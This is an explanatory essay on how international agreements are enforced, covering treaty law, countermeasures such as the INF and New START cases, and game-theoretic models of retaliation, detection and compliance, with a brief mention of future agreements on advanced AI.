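# Enforcement Capacity and the Stability of International Agreements, with Its Consequences for Agreements on Advanced AI

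## What enforcing an agreement between states means

States make agreements about matters such as weapons, trade, fish stocks and borders, but no higher authority can make them comply. In the study of international relations, enforcement means what other states do or threaten to do to a state that breaks an agreement. Many theorists hold that a demanding agreement between rivals lasts only if someone can and will punish a violator. Others think that states mostly keep their agreements for other reasons, and some think that threats do harm. Scholars have debated this in relation to treaties on arms, trade and the environment, and the answer matters for any international agreement that would limit the development or use of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

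### Why no court or police stands above states

Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, defines a treaty as a formal agreement between sovereign states, usually in writing, and estimates that some 3,000 multilateral and 27,000 bilateral treaties are in effect. A sovereign state recognises no legal superior, so it takes on a treaty obligation only by consenting to it, normally through ratification. The International Court of Justice likewise decides a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. A state can accept it in advance for legal disputes in general. According to the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, 74 of the 193 UN members have done so.

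If a state does not comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, Article 94 of the United Nations Charter allows the other party to turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures if it thinks them necessary. The Council has never taken such a measure, and Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, expect that it most likely never will. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, as the United States did after the Court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986 over US support for armed rebels there. The vetoed draft called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment (Security Council Report, *S/18428*).

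States nonetheless obey most of the Court's judgments. Garay and colleagues call compliance strong, though under growing pressure. Since no police force compels states to comply, something else must explain why they do. According to Simmons, the dominant view among scholars of international relations is that agreements without an outside enforcer must be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps the agreement as long as it gains more from continuing than from ending it. The parties enforce such an agreement themselves by reducing or cutting off the benefits that a violator would otherwise keep receiving. A violator may also lose the reputation it needs for its next agreement.

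### Agreement, verification, compliance and enforcement

People often confuse agreements, verification, compliance and enforcement. An agreement is the set of promises that states have made. Verification is finding out whether they are keeping those promises. Compliance is behaviour that conforms to the agreement, whatever the reason. Enforcement is any threatened or actual response that lowers what a state can expect to gain by breaking the agreement. A state has enforcement capacity when it is both able and willing to carry out such a response. The Security Council formally has wide powers, including the power to order sanctions, but a single veto kept it from acting in the Nicaragua case.

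States can verify that another state is violating an agreement and still fail to enforce it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, and the United States concluded in the 2010s that Russia was building such a missile. According to the White House (2019), nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings failed to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia denied the violation throughout.

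States can comply with a treaty at high rates without any enforcement if it requires little of them. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, notes that states have concluded more than 500 multilateral environmental agreements and that most commentators find they comply with them, yet the environment keeps deteriorating. Her explanation is that governments spend much time and money negotiating texts that only reflect their existing domestic policies. The same caution applies to the lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that "it is probably the case that" almost all nations observe almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time, a qualifier that, as Crossen points out, many of those who quote him omit. A compliance rate is hard to interpret without some measure of the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement makes states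 depart from what they would have done without it.

### A broad and a narrow meaning of enforcement

The broad definition of enforcement comes from political economy. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes enforcement as an overall strategy for shaping what leaders and officials expect to happen to them if they break an agreement. The strategy is meant to deter, so punishment is only one part of it, and states never have to carry it out if the strategy works. The penalties Downs counts include ad hoc economic sanctions by one or more states, withholding a promised loan or technology transfer, exclusion from another cooperative venture, and a retaliatory breach of the same agreement. He treats inflicting harm and withdrawing a benefit alike, because both reduce the net gain from cheating. The response also need not be in kind. States that catch a neighbour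 overfishing can fine it, recall some of their diplomats or break off talks on an unrelated subject instead of overfishing in return.

International lawyers tend to use the term more narrowly, to mean the penalties in the agreement's own text, the remedies in the general law of treaties, and public condemnation. Downs traces much of the disagreement between the two professions to this difference in usage. For example, he and two colleagues read fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or provided only for non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified a sanction, fine or other penalty procedure. A lawyer could fairly conclude from this that enforcement is uncommon. A political economist would answer that the parties to the other forty agreements can still cut aid, close a market or stop complying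 themselves, and that a government tempted to cheat knows this.

The two sides also differ over legitimacy. Many lawyers distrust penalties that one state imposes on its own authority, because mostly only strong states can use them. Political economists, as Downs admits, mostly avoid that question and treat such penalties as a fact of international relations.

### What the law allows an injured state to do

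A state can lawfully respond to some violations of a treaty by ceasing to perform it. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows this after a "material breach", meaning a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. The right is narrower in a treaty with many parties. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend its own performance only if the breach radically changes the position of every party, as one member's secret rearmament might do under a disarmament treaty.

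Countermeasures, by contrast, leave the treaty in force. The injured state breaks an obligation it owes the violator, under the same treaty or another one, and the violator's earlier breach excuses an act that would ordinarily be unlawful. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that codifies international law, set out the conditions in its articles on state responsibility. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It may act only against the responsible state, and its measures must be temporary and as far as possible reversible. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. A state that misjudges whether a breach has occurred acts at its own risk and may itself become the wrongdoer, which is one reason verification matters even to a state eager to retaliate. The articles are not a treaty, but the UN General Assembly took note of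 them in December 2001 and commended them to governments (Tams, 2002).

Countermeasures must also be proportionate, though tribunals have applied that test somewhat leniently. When France refused to let an American airline switch aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, the United States suspended all Air France flights to Los Angeles, and an arbitral tribunal accepted the response. In 1997, however, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was a disproportionate response to Hungary's breach of a treaty on joint dams.

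The International Law Commission holds that countermeasures are meant to induce compliance, not to punish. This puts the law somewhat at odds with deterrence. The Commission judges a countermeasure against the injury the victim suffered, together with the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. Deterrence depends on what the violator stands to gain, and Downs notes that this gain can easily exceed the victim's loss. Suppose a violation saves one state 20 million dollars and costs its neighbour 5 million. A response that cost the violator only 5 million would leave it 15 million ahead, so it would still have reason to repeat the violation.

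Some unfriendly responses need no legal excuse because they break no obligation. Lawyers call these retorsion, and examples include ending voluntary aid and limiting diplomatic contacts. But some treaties limit how their members may respond. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, must get authorisation from the organisation's Dispute Settlement Body before it suspends trade concessions to a member that has ignored a ruling.

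Finally, a state can leave. Many arms treaties contain a withdrawal clause. The one in the INF Treaty required no proof of a breach and allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), a note by the American Society of International Law, describes how the United States used two of these remedies at once in February 2019. It suspended its obligations immediately, citing Russia's material breach, and gave notice of withdrawal. President Putin announced Russia's own suspension the same day. The United States benefited because it was no longer the only side constrained by the ban. It is less clear whether the step hurt Russia, which was then free to build openly what the United States accused it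 of building in secret.

The United States took a milder course in 2023 over New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Russia had declared that it was suspending the treaty, which Washington considered legally invalid. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes four countermeasures. The United States withheld its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces, its notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers, its telemetry (flight data from missile tests), and the visas and flight clearances that Russian inspectors needed. It kept to the limits on the weapons themselves. All four measures took away information that Russia could have used to verify American compliance, so enforcing the treaty weakened its verification. The measures were light and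 easy to reverse, as the law requires them to be reversible. Moscow refused to change course in talks shortly before the June measures took effect, about two months after the first countermeasure, according to a US official cited in Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* (2023).

### Agreements that nobody gains by breaking

How much enforcement an agreement needs depends first on whether anyone has a motive to break it. Two neighbouring countries that divide up radio frequencies both want to avoid interference. Each may have preferred a different division, but once they settle on one, a country that broadcasts on the other's frequencies spoils its own signal too. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Downs's examples are rules for bank transfers between countries, emergencies at sea and notice of nuclear accidents.

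With an arms limit, by contrast, each side would rather have both keep the limit than have both ignore it, but would do even better by building weapons in secret while the other keeps it. Defection means breaking an agreement for one's own gain while others keep it, and the game in which both sides face this temptation is called the Prisoners' Dilemma. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and a higher number is better for the state that receives it.

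| | Both keep the agreement | A breaks it, B keeps it | Both break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio frequencies (coordination) | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Arms limit (Prisoners' Dilemma) | A 3, B 3 | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

In the radio case, A loses 3 by breaking the agreement, so no threat is necessary. In the arms case, A gains 2 by breaking it, so the penalty must be greater than 2 to make keeping the agreement the better choice. If the two states deal with each other repeatedly, B can impose that penalty later by no longer cooperating. The necessary penalty grows with the gain from breaking the agreement, so deeper agreements should need stronger enforcement.

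Treaties often mix the two kinds. While the United States withheld its New START notifications, it kept notifying Russia of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Neither country gains if the other mistakes a test for an attack, so the launch notices come close to pure coordination. Downs allows that a state whose power has grown might break even a coordination agreement to force a renegotiation on better terms, in which case the threat of a penalty would make the old terms more secure.

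### The weak and the strong form of the thesis

The claim that agreements need enforcement has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that an agreement is more likely to last, or can require more of its members, if they expect to lose something by violating it. The strong form is that no demanding agreement between rivals lasts without enforcement. The White House came close to the strong form when it said in its statement on the INF Treaty that "violations must have consequences" and that arms control agreements must be "verifiable and enforceable". Downs is more careful, denying that enforcement is always essential or even always possible. He limits the claim to agreements that resemble a Prisoners' Dilemma, which he thinks need some kind of enforcement, and he thinks its importance usually rises with the depth of the agreement.

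The broad definition makes the strong form harder to test. Parties to almost any agreement can stop cooperating if another party cheats, so a defender of the strong form could attribute any lasting treaty to enforcement. Downs himself concedes that the theory is difficult to check because so many enforcement strategies fit it. To test it fairly, researchers have to judge, before the outcome is known, whether the other parties have the capacity to make a violation unprofitable and the will to do so. One deep and lasting agreement between rivals who lacked that capacity would refute the strong form but not the weak form.

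Several schools reject the thesis or emphasize other factors. Managerial theorists attribute most violations to unclear texts and to governments that lack the means to comply, so they prefer assistance and negotiation to penalties. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) summarizes the managerial message as saying that compliance is good and has been achieved with little attention to enforcement. Transformationalists believe that membership gradually changes what states want, and that the threat of penalties deters states from joining and sours discussion among those that do. Many realists regard treaties as a by-product of power and interest, with little influence of their own. Constructivists argue that states comply because their leaders have come to accept the norms a treaty expresses. Xinyuan Dai, whose work Simmons surveys, argues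 that the pressure to comply comes from voters at home who learn from treaty bodies that their government is violating the agreement.

In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Stephan also worries that coercion by outsiders can crowd out the parties' own efforts to hold each other to a bargain, as some studies of private contracts suggest. Hegemonic stability theorists accept that rules need an enforcer and expect a single dominant state to fill that role.

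## How the threat of retaliation keeps rivals to an agreement

As long as two rivals keep dealing with each other, each can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites: a state leaves its rival's satellites alone because the rival could shoot down that state's satellites in return. Game theorists study such threats with the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, which they use to work out when both sides will keep to an agreement whose terms are already set. The payoffs and probabilities below are hypothetical.

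### The basic condition

Two states choose in every period, say every year, whether to comply with an arms limit or to cheat. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier arms-limit example, and theorists label them with four letters:

- T = 5 if it cheats alone (the temptation)
- R = 3 if both comply (the reward)
- P = 1 if both cheat (the punishment)
- S = 0 if it complies while the other cheats (the sucker's payoff)

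The game is a Prisoners' Dilemma because T > R > P > S. Theorists usually also require R to be greater than the average of T and S, here 2.5, so that the states do better by always complying than by taking turns cheating. If the states play only once, each should cheat, because cheating gives it a higher payoff whatever the other does. Both then get 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both complied.

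When rivals deal with each other repeatedly, whether they keep to an agreement depends on how much they care about later periods. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 today if it arrives next year and 0.81 if it arrives in two years. The discount factor also covers the chance that the relationship will end. If a state weights next year's payoff at 0.95 but sees a 10% chance that the relationship will end before then, it behaves as if δ were 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

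If a state receives a payoff of 3 in every period, its discounted total is 3/(1−δ). Multiplying a discounted total by (1−δ) converts it to an average per period, here 3, which is easier to compare with the numbers above.

Now suppose that each state complies until the other cheats and then cheats for ever. Theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. A state that cheats against it receives T once and P in every later period, an average of (1−δ)T + δP. A state that complies receives R. Complying is at least as good if

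R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, which rearranges to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 2/4, so the threat works if δ is at least 0.5. A state with δ = 0.9 gets an average payoff of 1.4 from cheating, less than the 3 it gets from complying. A state with δ = 0.3 gets 3.8 from cheating, so it will cheat.

McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, derive the same condition and call the grim trigger the limiting case. The grim trigger ends cooperation permanently, which is the harshest penalty available inside the game, so if it does not deter two states from cheating, no milder withdrawal of cooperation will. States can add penalties from outside the game, such as trade sanctions, which lower P, the cheater's payoff after a breach. If sanctions cut P from 1 to −1, the required δ would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33.

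The threat is also credible in the limited sense that the victim sacrifices nothing by retaliating, because once each state expects the other to cheat, its best reply is to cheat too. Third parties who punish a violator often do lose something by doing so. A rise in the temptation can still break the agreement. In an example from McGillivray and Smith, the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the required δ is also 0.5. If an outside event raises the temptation from 4 to 10 for one period, the required δ in that period rises to 0.875.

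### Slow and uncertain detection

The basic condition assumes that the victim sees the violation at once and responds in the next period. Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that reciprocity depends partly on being able to tell cooperation from defection. In arms control, states often have trouble telling the two apart, and violators try to make it harder.

Let k be the detection lag, the number of periods between the start of a violation and the first response. The cheater then receives T for k periods and P afterwards, and the condition becomes

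δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With k = 1 this is the basic condition. With k = 4, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84, and with k = 10 it must be at least about 0.93. Retaliation after a lag of six periods still deters a state with δ = 0.9, but after seven periods it does not. Heavier penalties can make up for some of the delay. For example, the sanctions that pushed P down to −1 would lower the required δ for a lag of four periods from 0.84 to about 0.76.

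The formula assumes that the victim can still retaliate after the lag. If cheating could put a state beyond the reach of retaliation, no later punishment would offset the gain, and no value of δ would be high enough to deter cheating.

Detection may also be a matter of chance. Suppose that inspectors have a probability q of catching a violation in each period in which it goes on. By cheating for one period, a state gains T−R right away. With probability q it then loses R−P in every period that follows. In averages per period, the threat deters it if

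(1−δ)(T−R) ≤ δq(R−P).

Here T−R and R−P are both 2, so the condition reduces to δ ≥ 1/(1+q). If inspectors always catch the cheater, the required δ is 0.5 again. It rises to 0.8 if they have a one-in-four chance of catching the cheater each period, and to about 0.91 if the chance is one in ten.

If a violation has a one-in-four chance of being detected each period, it lasts four periods on average. The required δ is then 0.8, compared with 0.84 when detection always takes four periods. It is lower because a state that faces random detection may lose all further gains after the first period, and the early periods count most. An inspection that could come at any time therefore deters somewhat better than one that always comes after four periods, even though the average delay is the same.

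### False alarms

Inspectors can also accuse a state that has complied. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson list several sources of uncertainty in arms races, including imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation and control. Any of these could produce a false alarm. An analyst may mistake a civilian rocket test for a missile test, or a local commander may act without his government's orders.

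Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that in each period there is a 5% chance that a false alarm sets off permanent retaliation, although both states have complied. Call the average value of the agreement V. The states receive 3 in the current period, and after it they have a 95% chance of continuing as before and a 5% chance of falling to 1 for ever:

V = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 1)

The solution is V = 0.345/0.145, or about 2.4. Without an agreement each state would get 1, so the false alarms destroy about three tenths of what the two states gain by agreeing.

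False alarms also weaken deterrence. A state that may lose its partner's cooperation even if it complies has less reason to comply, and the agreement it would lose by cheating is worth less. With δ = 0.9 and no false alarms, an 11% chance of detection per period is enough to deter cheating. If there is a 5% chance of a false alarm per period, the chance of detection must rise to about 21%.

Permanent retaliation maximizes the harm from each false alarm. A shorter punishment does less harm, and it still deters cheating if it takes away what a cheater gains. The next table shows some combinations for δ = 0.9. Each temporary punishment in the table is the shortest that still deters, and both states go back to complying when it ends.

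| Chance per period of catching a cheater | Chance per period of a false alarm | Length of punishment | Average value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | permanent | 3.00 |
| 100% | 5% | permanent | 2.38 |
| 100% | 5% | 2 periods | 2.84 |
| 25% | 5% | permanent | 2.38 |
| 25% | 5% | 13 periods | 2.50 |
| 15% | 1% | 19 periods | 2.86 |

Better detection allows shorter punishments, which reduce the damage from false alarms. If detection is certain, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating. If inspectors catch a cheater only a quarter of the time, the punishment must last 13 periods, and the states lose most of the benefit of making it temporary.

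In the last row, the victim waits for stronger evidence before it retaliates, so it catches real cheating less often (15% instead of 25%) but also makes fewer false accusations (1% instead of 5%). Deterring cheating then takes a longer punishment, 19 periods instead of 13, but the agreement is worth more because the two states seldom go through it.

Drawing on his work with David Rocke, Downs recommends this combination of a heavy penalty and a high standard of evidence for imposing it. The poorer the information, the more evidence a state should require before it retaliates. He also explains that governments adopt such policies less often than they should because a government that waits for better evidence can be accused of ignoring treaty violations. As a result, politicians retaliate against violations that never happened, and cooperation breaks down more often than it needs to.

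A stricter standard of proof does not always help, though. It helps in the table because false alarms fall much faster than detection. If a stricter standard cut detection to 15% but left false alarms at 5%, even permanent retaliation would fail to deter. Whether it helps depends on the quality of the additional evidence, and a violator who knows the standard can try to stay just below it.

### Tit-for-tat and the way back to cooperation

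The best-known strategy that allows compliance to resume after a violation is tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in the 1980s with two computer tournaments of the repeated game. A state that plays tit-for-tat complies in the first period and then copies what the other state did in the previous period. It therefore responds to each violation with a single violation of its own, and resumes compliance one period after the other state does.

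Tit-for-tat is milder than the grim trigger, so it requires more patience. A state can cheat once, accept one period of retaliation and then return to good terms. It gains 2 in the first period and loses 3 in the second, when it complies while the other side retaliates. Cheating once brings no net gain only if 3δ is at least 2, so δ must be at least two thirds, compared with one half under the grim trigger. Downs argues more generally that stronger punishments deter whenever tit-for-tat does, and sometimes also when states care too little about the future for tit-for-tat to work.

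Tit-for-tat also works badly when there are false alarms. Suppose that A and B both play it, and A wrongly concludes that B has cheated. A retaliates by cheating in the next period. B retaliates one period later, by which time A is complying again, and A then retaliates in turn. The two states alternate in cheating, with an average payoff of about 2.5 each, until another mistake changes the pattern, possibly for the worse. Downs describes this as a downward spiral of retaliation and counter-retaliation. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, an influential article, likewise concludes that perceptions are always significant and often decisive, and that whether reciprocity works depends partly on the institutions within which states negotiate.

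The spiral continues partly because B does not know that A made a mistake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, examine how much this matters. Unlike in a Prisoners' Dilemma, most states in their game prefer peace as long as the other side is peaceful, but each fears that its rival is a type that always acts aggressively. Now and then a state mistakes a peaceful act for an aggressive one. If both states can see what signal the other received, two peaceful states are certain to settle on peace eventually, because each understands why the other reacted as it did. If each sees only its own signal, a single mistake at the start can trap them in conflict for ever, at least when it makes them mistrustful enough, because the state whose act was misread sees the other's retaliation but not the mistake that caused it.

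In another version of the model, states remember only the most recent act. Conflict and peace then alternate, and the states spend a substantial share of the time in conflict even if mistakes become extremely rare. The rarer mistakes are, the more convincing each one is, so mistrust lasts longer. This result may not apply directly to an arms treaty, whose parties keep records and hold talks, but it suggests that lowering the rate of false alarms may not be enough, and that it also matters whether the two sides see the same evidence. When the United States withheld New START data, for example, the two sides had less evidence in common.

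McGillivray and Smith propose another way to restore cooperation, by punishing the leader who broke the agreement instead of the whole country. Other states refuse to cooperate as long as that leader holds office and resume cooperation under a successor. Citizens can then end the punishment by replacing the leader. In the model, they will do so if they lose no more by removing the leader than (R−P)δ/(1−δ), the value of getting cooperation back. With the payoffs used here and δ = 0.9, that value is 18, or nine times what they lose in one year of punishment.

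A leader who expects to lose office for breaking the agreement also has a personal reason to comply. If holding office is worth 4 per period to him, the required δ drops from one half to one third. The argument fails where citizens cannot easily remove their leaders, and the hostility may then last as long as the leader does. McGillivray and Smith mention Jordan, whose king refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after the Gulf War, then offered it money and trade when the king died in 1999, although few of its policies seemed to have changed.

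States may also want mild penalties because they expect to be tempted to break the agreement themselves. Downs uses this to explain the weak enforcement provisions of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the WTO. Governments usually gained from free trade, but they knew that in a severe recession domestic industries might press them for protection. They could not specify in advance when this would happen, and they feared that others would abuse an open-ended exception. On this account, they settled on penalties high enough to discourage frequent violations but low enough to accept in an emergency. The members of an agreement may therefore have chosen weak penalties so that it could survive occasional cheating. This design suits tariffs better than weapons, since a single violation of a tariff agreement seldom threatens the other side's security.

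### What the folk theorem proves

The grim trigger and tit-for-tat are two of the many strategies that can support cooperation. The folk theorem covers all of them. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states that if players are sufficiently patient, any outcome they could reach that gives each of them more than the worst the others could force on it can arise in equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own strategy. In the arms example, a state can always get at least 1 by cheating, so the theorem covers every pair of average payoffs above 1 that the states could reach, including 3 for each.

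Fudenberg and Maskin showed that this remains true when players discount the future and every threat must be one they would want to carry out. Earlier proofs had dropped one requirement or the other. In one, developed by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley and separately by Ariel Rubinstein, the players punish a cheater only long enough to wipe out the gain from cheating. Any player who fails to help punish the cheater is punished next, and so is anyone who fails to punish that player. Fudenberg and Maskin found that such chains of threats can fail once players discount the future, because each punishment may have to be harsher than the last. For two players, they solved this by having both punish each other for a fixed period. For more players, they needed a further condition that allows the group to reward those who punish.

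The theorem shows that rivals can cooperate without an authority above them, but it does not predict that they will. If both states cheat in every period, neither gains by complying alone, so permanent cheating is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. Unequal bargains can be stable too. If B always complies while A openly cheats every second year, A averages about 4 and B about 1.5. B may put up with this because it would get only 1 if the arrangement collapsed. According to Rasmusen (1992), the theorem means that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. It does not determine which of them the states will reach, and the patience it requires may be more than real governments have.

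The basic theorem also requires a game without a known end. If both states know which period is the last, they will cheat in it because no one can punish them afterwards. Since they will cheat in the last period whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin note that in experiments people often cooperate anyway when the game is long. One explanation is that a player who is not quite sure what the other wants, or how rationally the other behaves, may benefit from keeping a reputation for cooperating.

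The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation even when monitoring is imperfect. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extends the result to players who see only an uncertain public signal of what the others did. The main requirement is that cheating by one player leaves a different pattern of evidence from cheating by another. If two states share a fishing ground and observe only that the stock has shrunk, they cannot tell which of them overfished, so they do not know which to punish. Satellite images of each fleet would distinguish overfishing by one from overfishing by the other, even if the images were often unclear. The theorem still assumes very patient players and a signal that everyone can see.

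### Whether the victim would rather start again

A victim may not want to carry out a long punishment. Under the grim trigger, both states receive 1 per period after a breach, although they could receive 3 by returning to the agreement. The cheater can propose a fresh start, and the victim would gain by accepting. A state that foresees this will cheat, collect 5 and go back to 3 in the next period. The threat that supported the agreement is therefore not credible if both sides can always renegotiate.

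In 1983 the economist Joseph Farrell proposed that theorists should count only equilibria that survive such renegotiation. He conjectured that in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma only permanent cheating would pass this test. According to a review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, the paper showed that his conjecture was "spectacularly wrong". If the players are patient enough, they can sustain cooperation with punishments that benefit the punisher.

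In the arms example, such a punishment could require the cheater to comply for one period while the victim does not, so the cheater receives 0 and the victim 5. Both then return to the agreement. The victim has no reason to cancel the punishment, because it earns more during that period than it would by forgiving at once. The cheater accepts because refusing would only postpone its return to 3. The punishment deters cheating if δ is at least two thirds, because a gain of 2 now is then worth no more than a loss of 3 in the next period. If the punishment lasts two periods, a δ of about 0.58 is enough.

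The reply is sufficient for the simple model but harder to apply to states. A government that has broken an arms treaty would have to disarm while its rival openly kept building, and few governments could defend that at home. Compensation or unusually intrusive inspections might serve a similar purpose, because they too leave the victim better off than an immediate pardon would. International law offers limited support for such penance, since countermeasures are not meant to punish.

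Economists also disagree about what makes an agreement renegotiation-proof and have proposed several definitions. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls the satisfactory treatment of renegotiation a longstanding challenge and offers its own approach, under which renegotiation-proof outcomes always exist. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistaken step in a proof that Farrell and Maskin had published thirty years earlier, and gave a correct proof under slightly more demanding conditions.

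## Whether states comply without punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that expected gain is seldom the reason a state breaks an agreement, contrary to what the repeated game assumes. They blame unclear texts, a lack of means to comply, and the time it takes to change an economy or a society. If they are right, threats of punishment do not address the causes of most breaches. Scholars call this view the managerial theory because it treats a breach as a problem for the parties to manage together.

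### Why most breaches may not be deliberate

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to keep their treaties, though they doubt that anyone could prove it. They ask, for example, how a statistician would weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They think the opposite assumption, that states keep their word only when it suits them, cannot be proved either. They prefer their own assumption because it is more useful to someone who wants to improve compliance.

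They also give three reasons why it is plausible. Governments don't have time to reconsider every commitment, so officials follow a treaty by routine unless something forces them to reconsider it. States also help write the treaties they sign, so the text usually reflects their interests to some degree. For example, nine US departments and offices cleared the American position on the 1985 ozone convention after the State Department had drafted it. Finally, officials think they ought to obey the law, so a colleague who proposes an outright violation has to persuade the others.

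Their example of this last point is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences. They argue that without the treaty, the United States would have answered a new Soviet defence system with a limited military or political step. If the same system had violated the treaty, the American reaction would have been hostile in every area and would have put cooperation at risk for a long time. The example also supports the other side, because a government that complies for fear of such a reaction is responding to enforcement in the broad sense.

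When states do fall short, the first explanation Chayes and Chayes consider is ambiguity in the treaty's text. Negotiators cannot foresee every case, and they often cover a disagreement with wording that each side can read in its own way. The GATT, for instance, prohibited import quotas. When American steel producers demanded protection from Japanese imports, US trade lawyers devised an arrangement in which private Japanese firms "voluntarily" limited their sales. The United States imposed no official quota, so it is debatable whether it broke the rules.

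Lack of capacity matters most when a treaty regulates private behaviour. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%, a government must change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. These changes also take time, so early compliance checks will find more violations than later ones. Many treaties allow for this by starting with modest duties. The members of a 1979 convention on air pollution at first agreed only to cooperate, then added limits on sulphur in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988.

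On this account, states rarely violate agreements deliberately. Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which there was a serious question whether to honour an inconvenient commitment. The figure is hard to interpret, because a country that avoids inconvenient commitments will seldom have to decide whether to honour one.

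### Persuasion instead of sanctions

Chayes and Chayes concluded in a 1995 book that if most violations are not wilful, "coercive enforcement is as misguided as it is costly" (quoted in Tallberg, *Paths to Compliance*, 2002). They recommend a remedy for each cause: procedures for settling disputes about what the text means, technical and financial help for governments that cannot comply, and more openness about what each party is doing.

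In practice, these remedies are combined in a long process of persuasion. The other parties ask a state to explain its conduct. If it says the text is unclear, they clarify it, and if it says it can't afford to comply, they offer help. Once it has no excuses left, the state must either comply or openly defy the treaty, which Chayes and Chayes consider a very uncomfortable position even for a powerful state.

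Treaty members tolerate some violations as long as the agreement serves its purpose, much as American police tolerate drivers who exceed the speed limit by about ten miles an hour. The United States, for instance, protested for years about a Soviet radar that broke the ABM Treaty but never seriously considered withdrawing. The tolerable level of violations falls as the parties rely more on one another, so it should be lower for security treaties. Past some threshold, violations may cause the whole agreement to collapse.

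Chayes and Chayes accept coercion in flagrant cases, and some of the successes they cite involve threats. Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions. In 1989 it accepted a ban on ivory imports after the United States had hinted at trade sanctions and other treaty members had threatened not to hold their next conference in Kyoto. The managerial theory is therefore less opposed to enforcement than its slogans suggest. It rejects sanctions as the main way to secure compliance.

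### The reply that states choose easy agreements

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high and that states seldom punish violations, but they deny that this makes punishment unimportant. They compare the managerial school to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music programmes have done any harm. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier pieces.

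States choose which treaties to sign. If they expect that nobody will enforce a demanding agreement, they may sign an easy one instead and comply with it. Compliance would then be high and punishment rare, but the states would have given up most of the potential benefits of deeper cooperation.

Downs and colleagues use a model of two states negotiating over tariffs to show how quickly the need for punishment can grow. Without an agreement, each state would set its tariff at 100%. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the assumed payoffs, but the model illustrates why compliance with shallow agreements is weak evidence that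 states would comply with deep ones.

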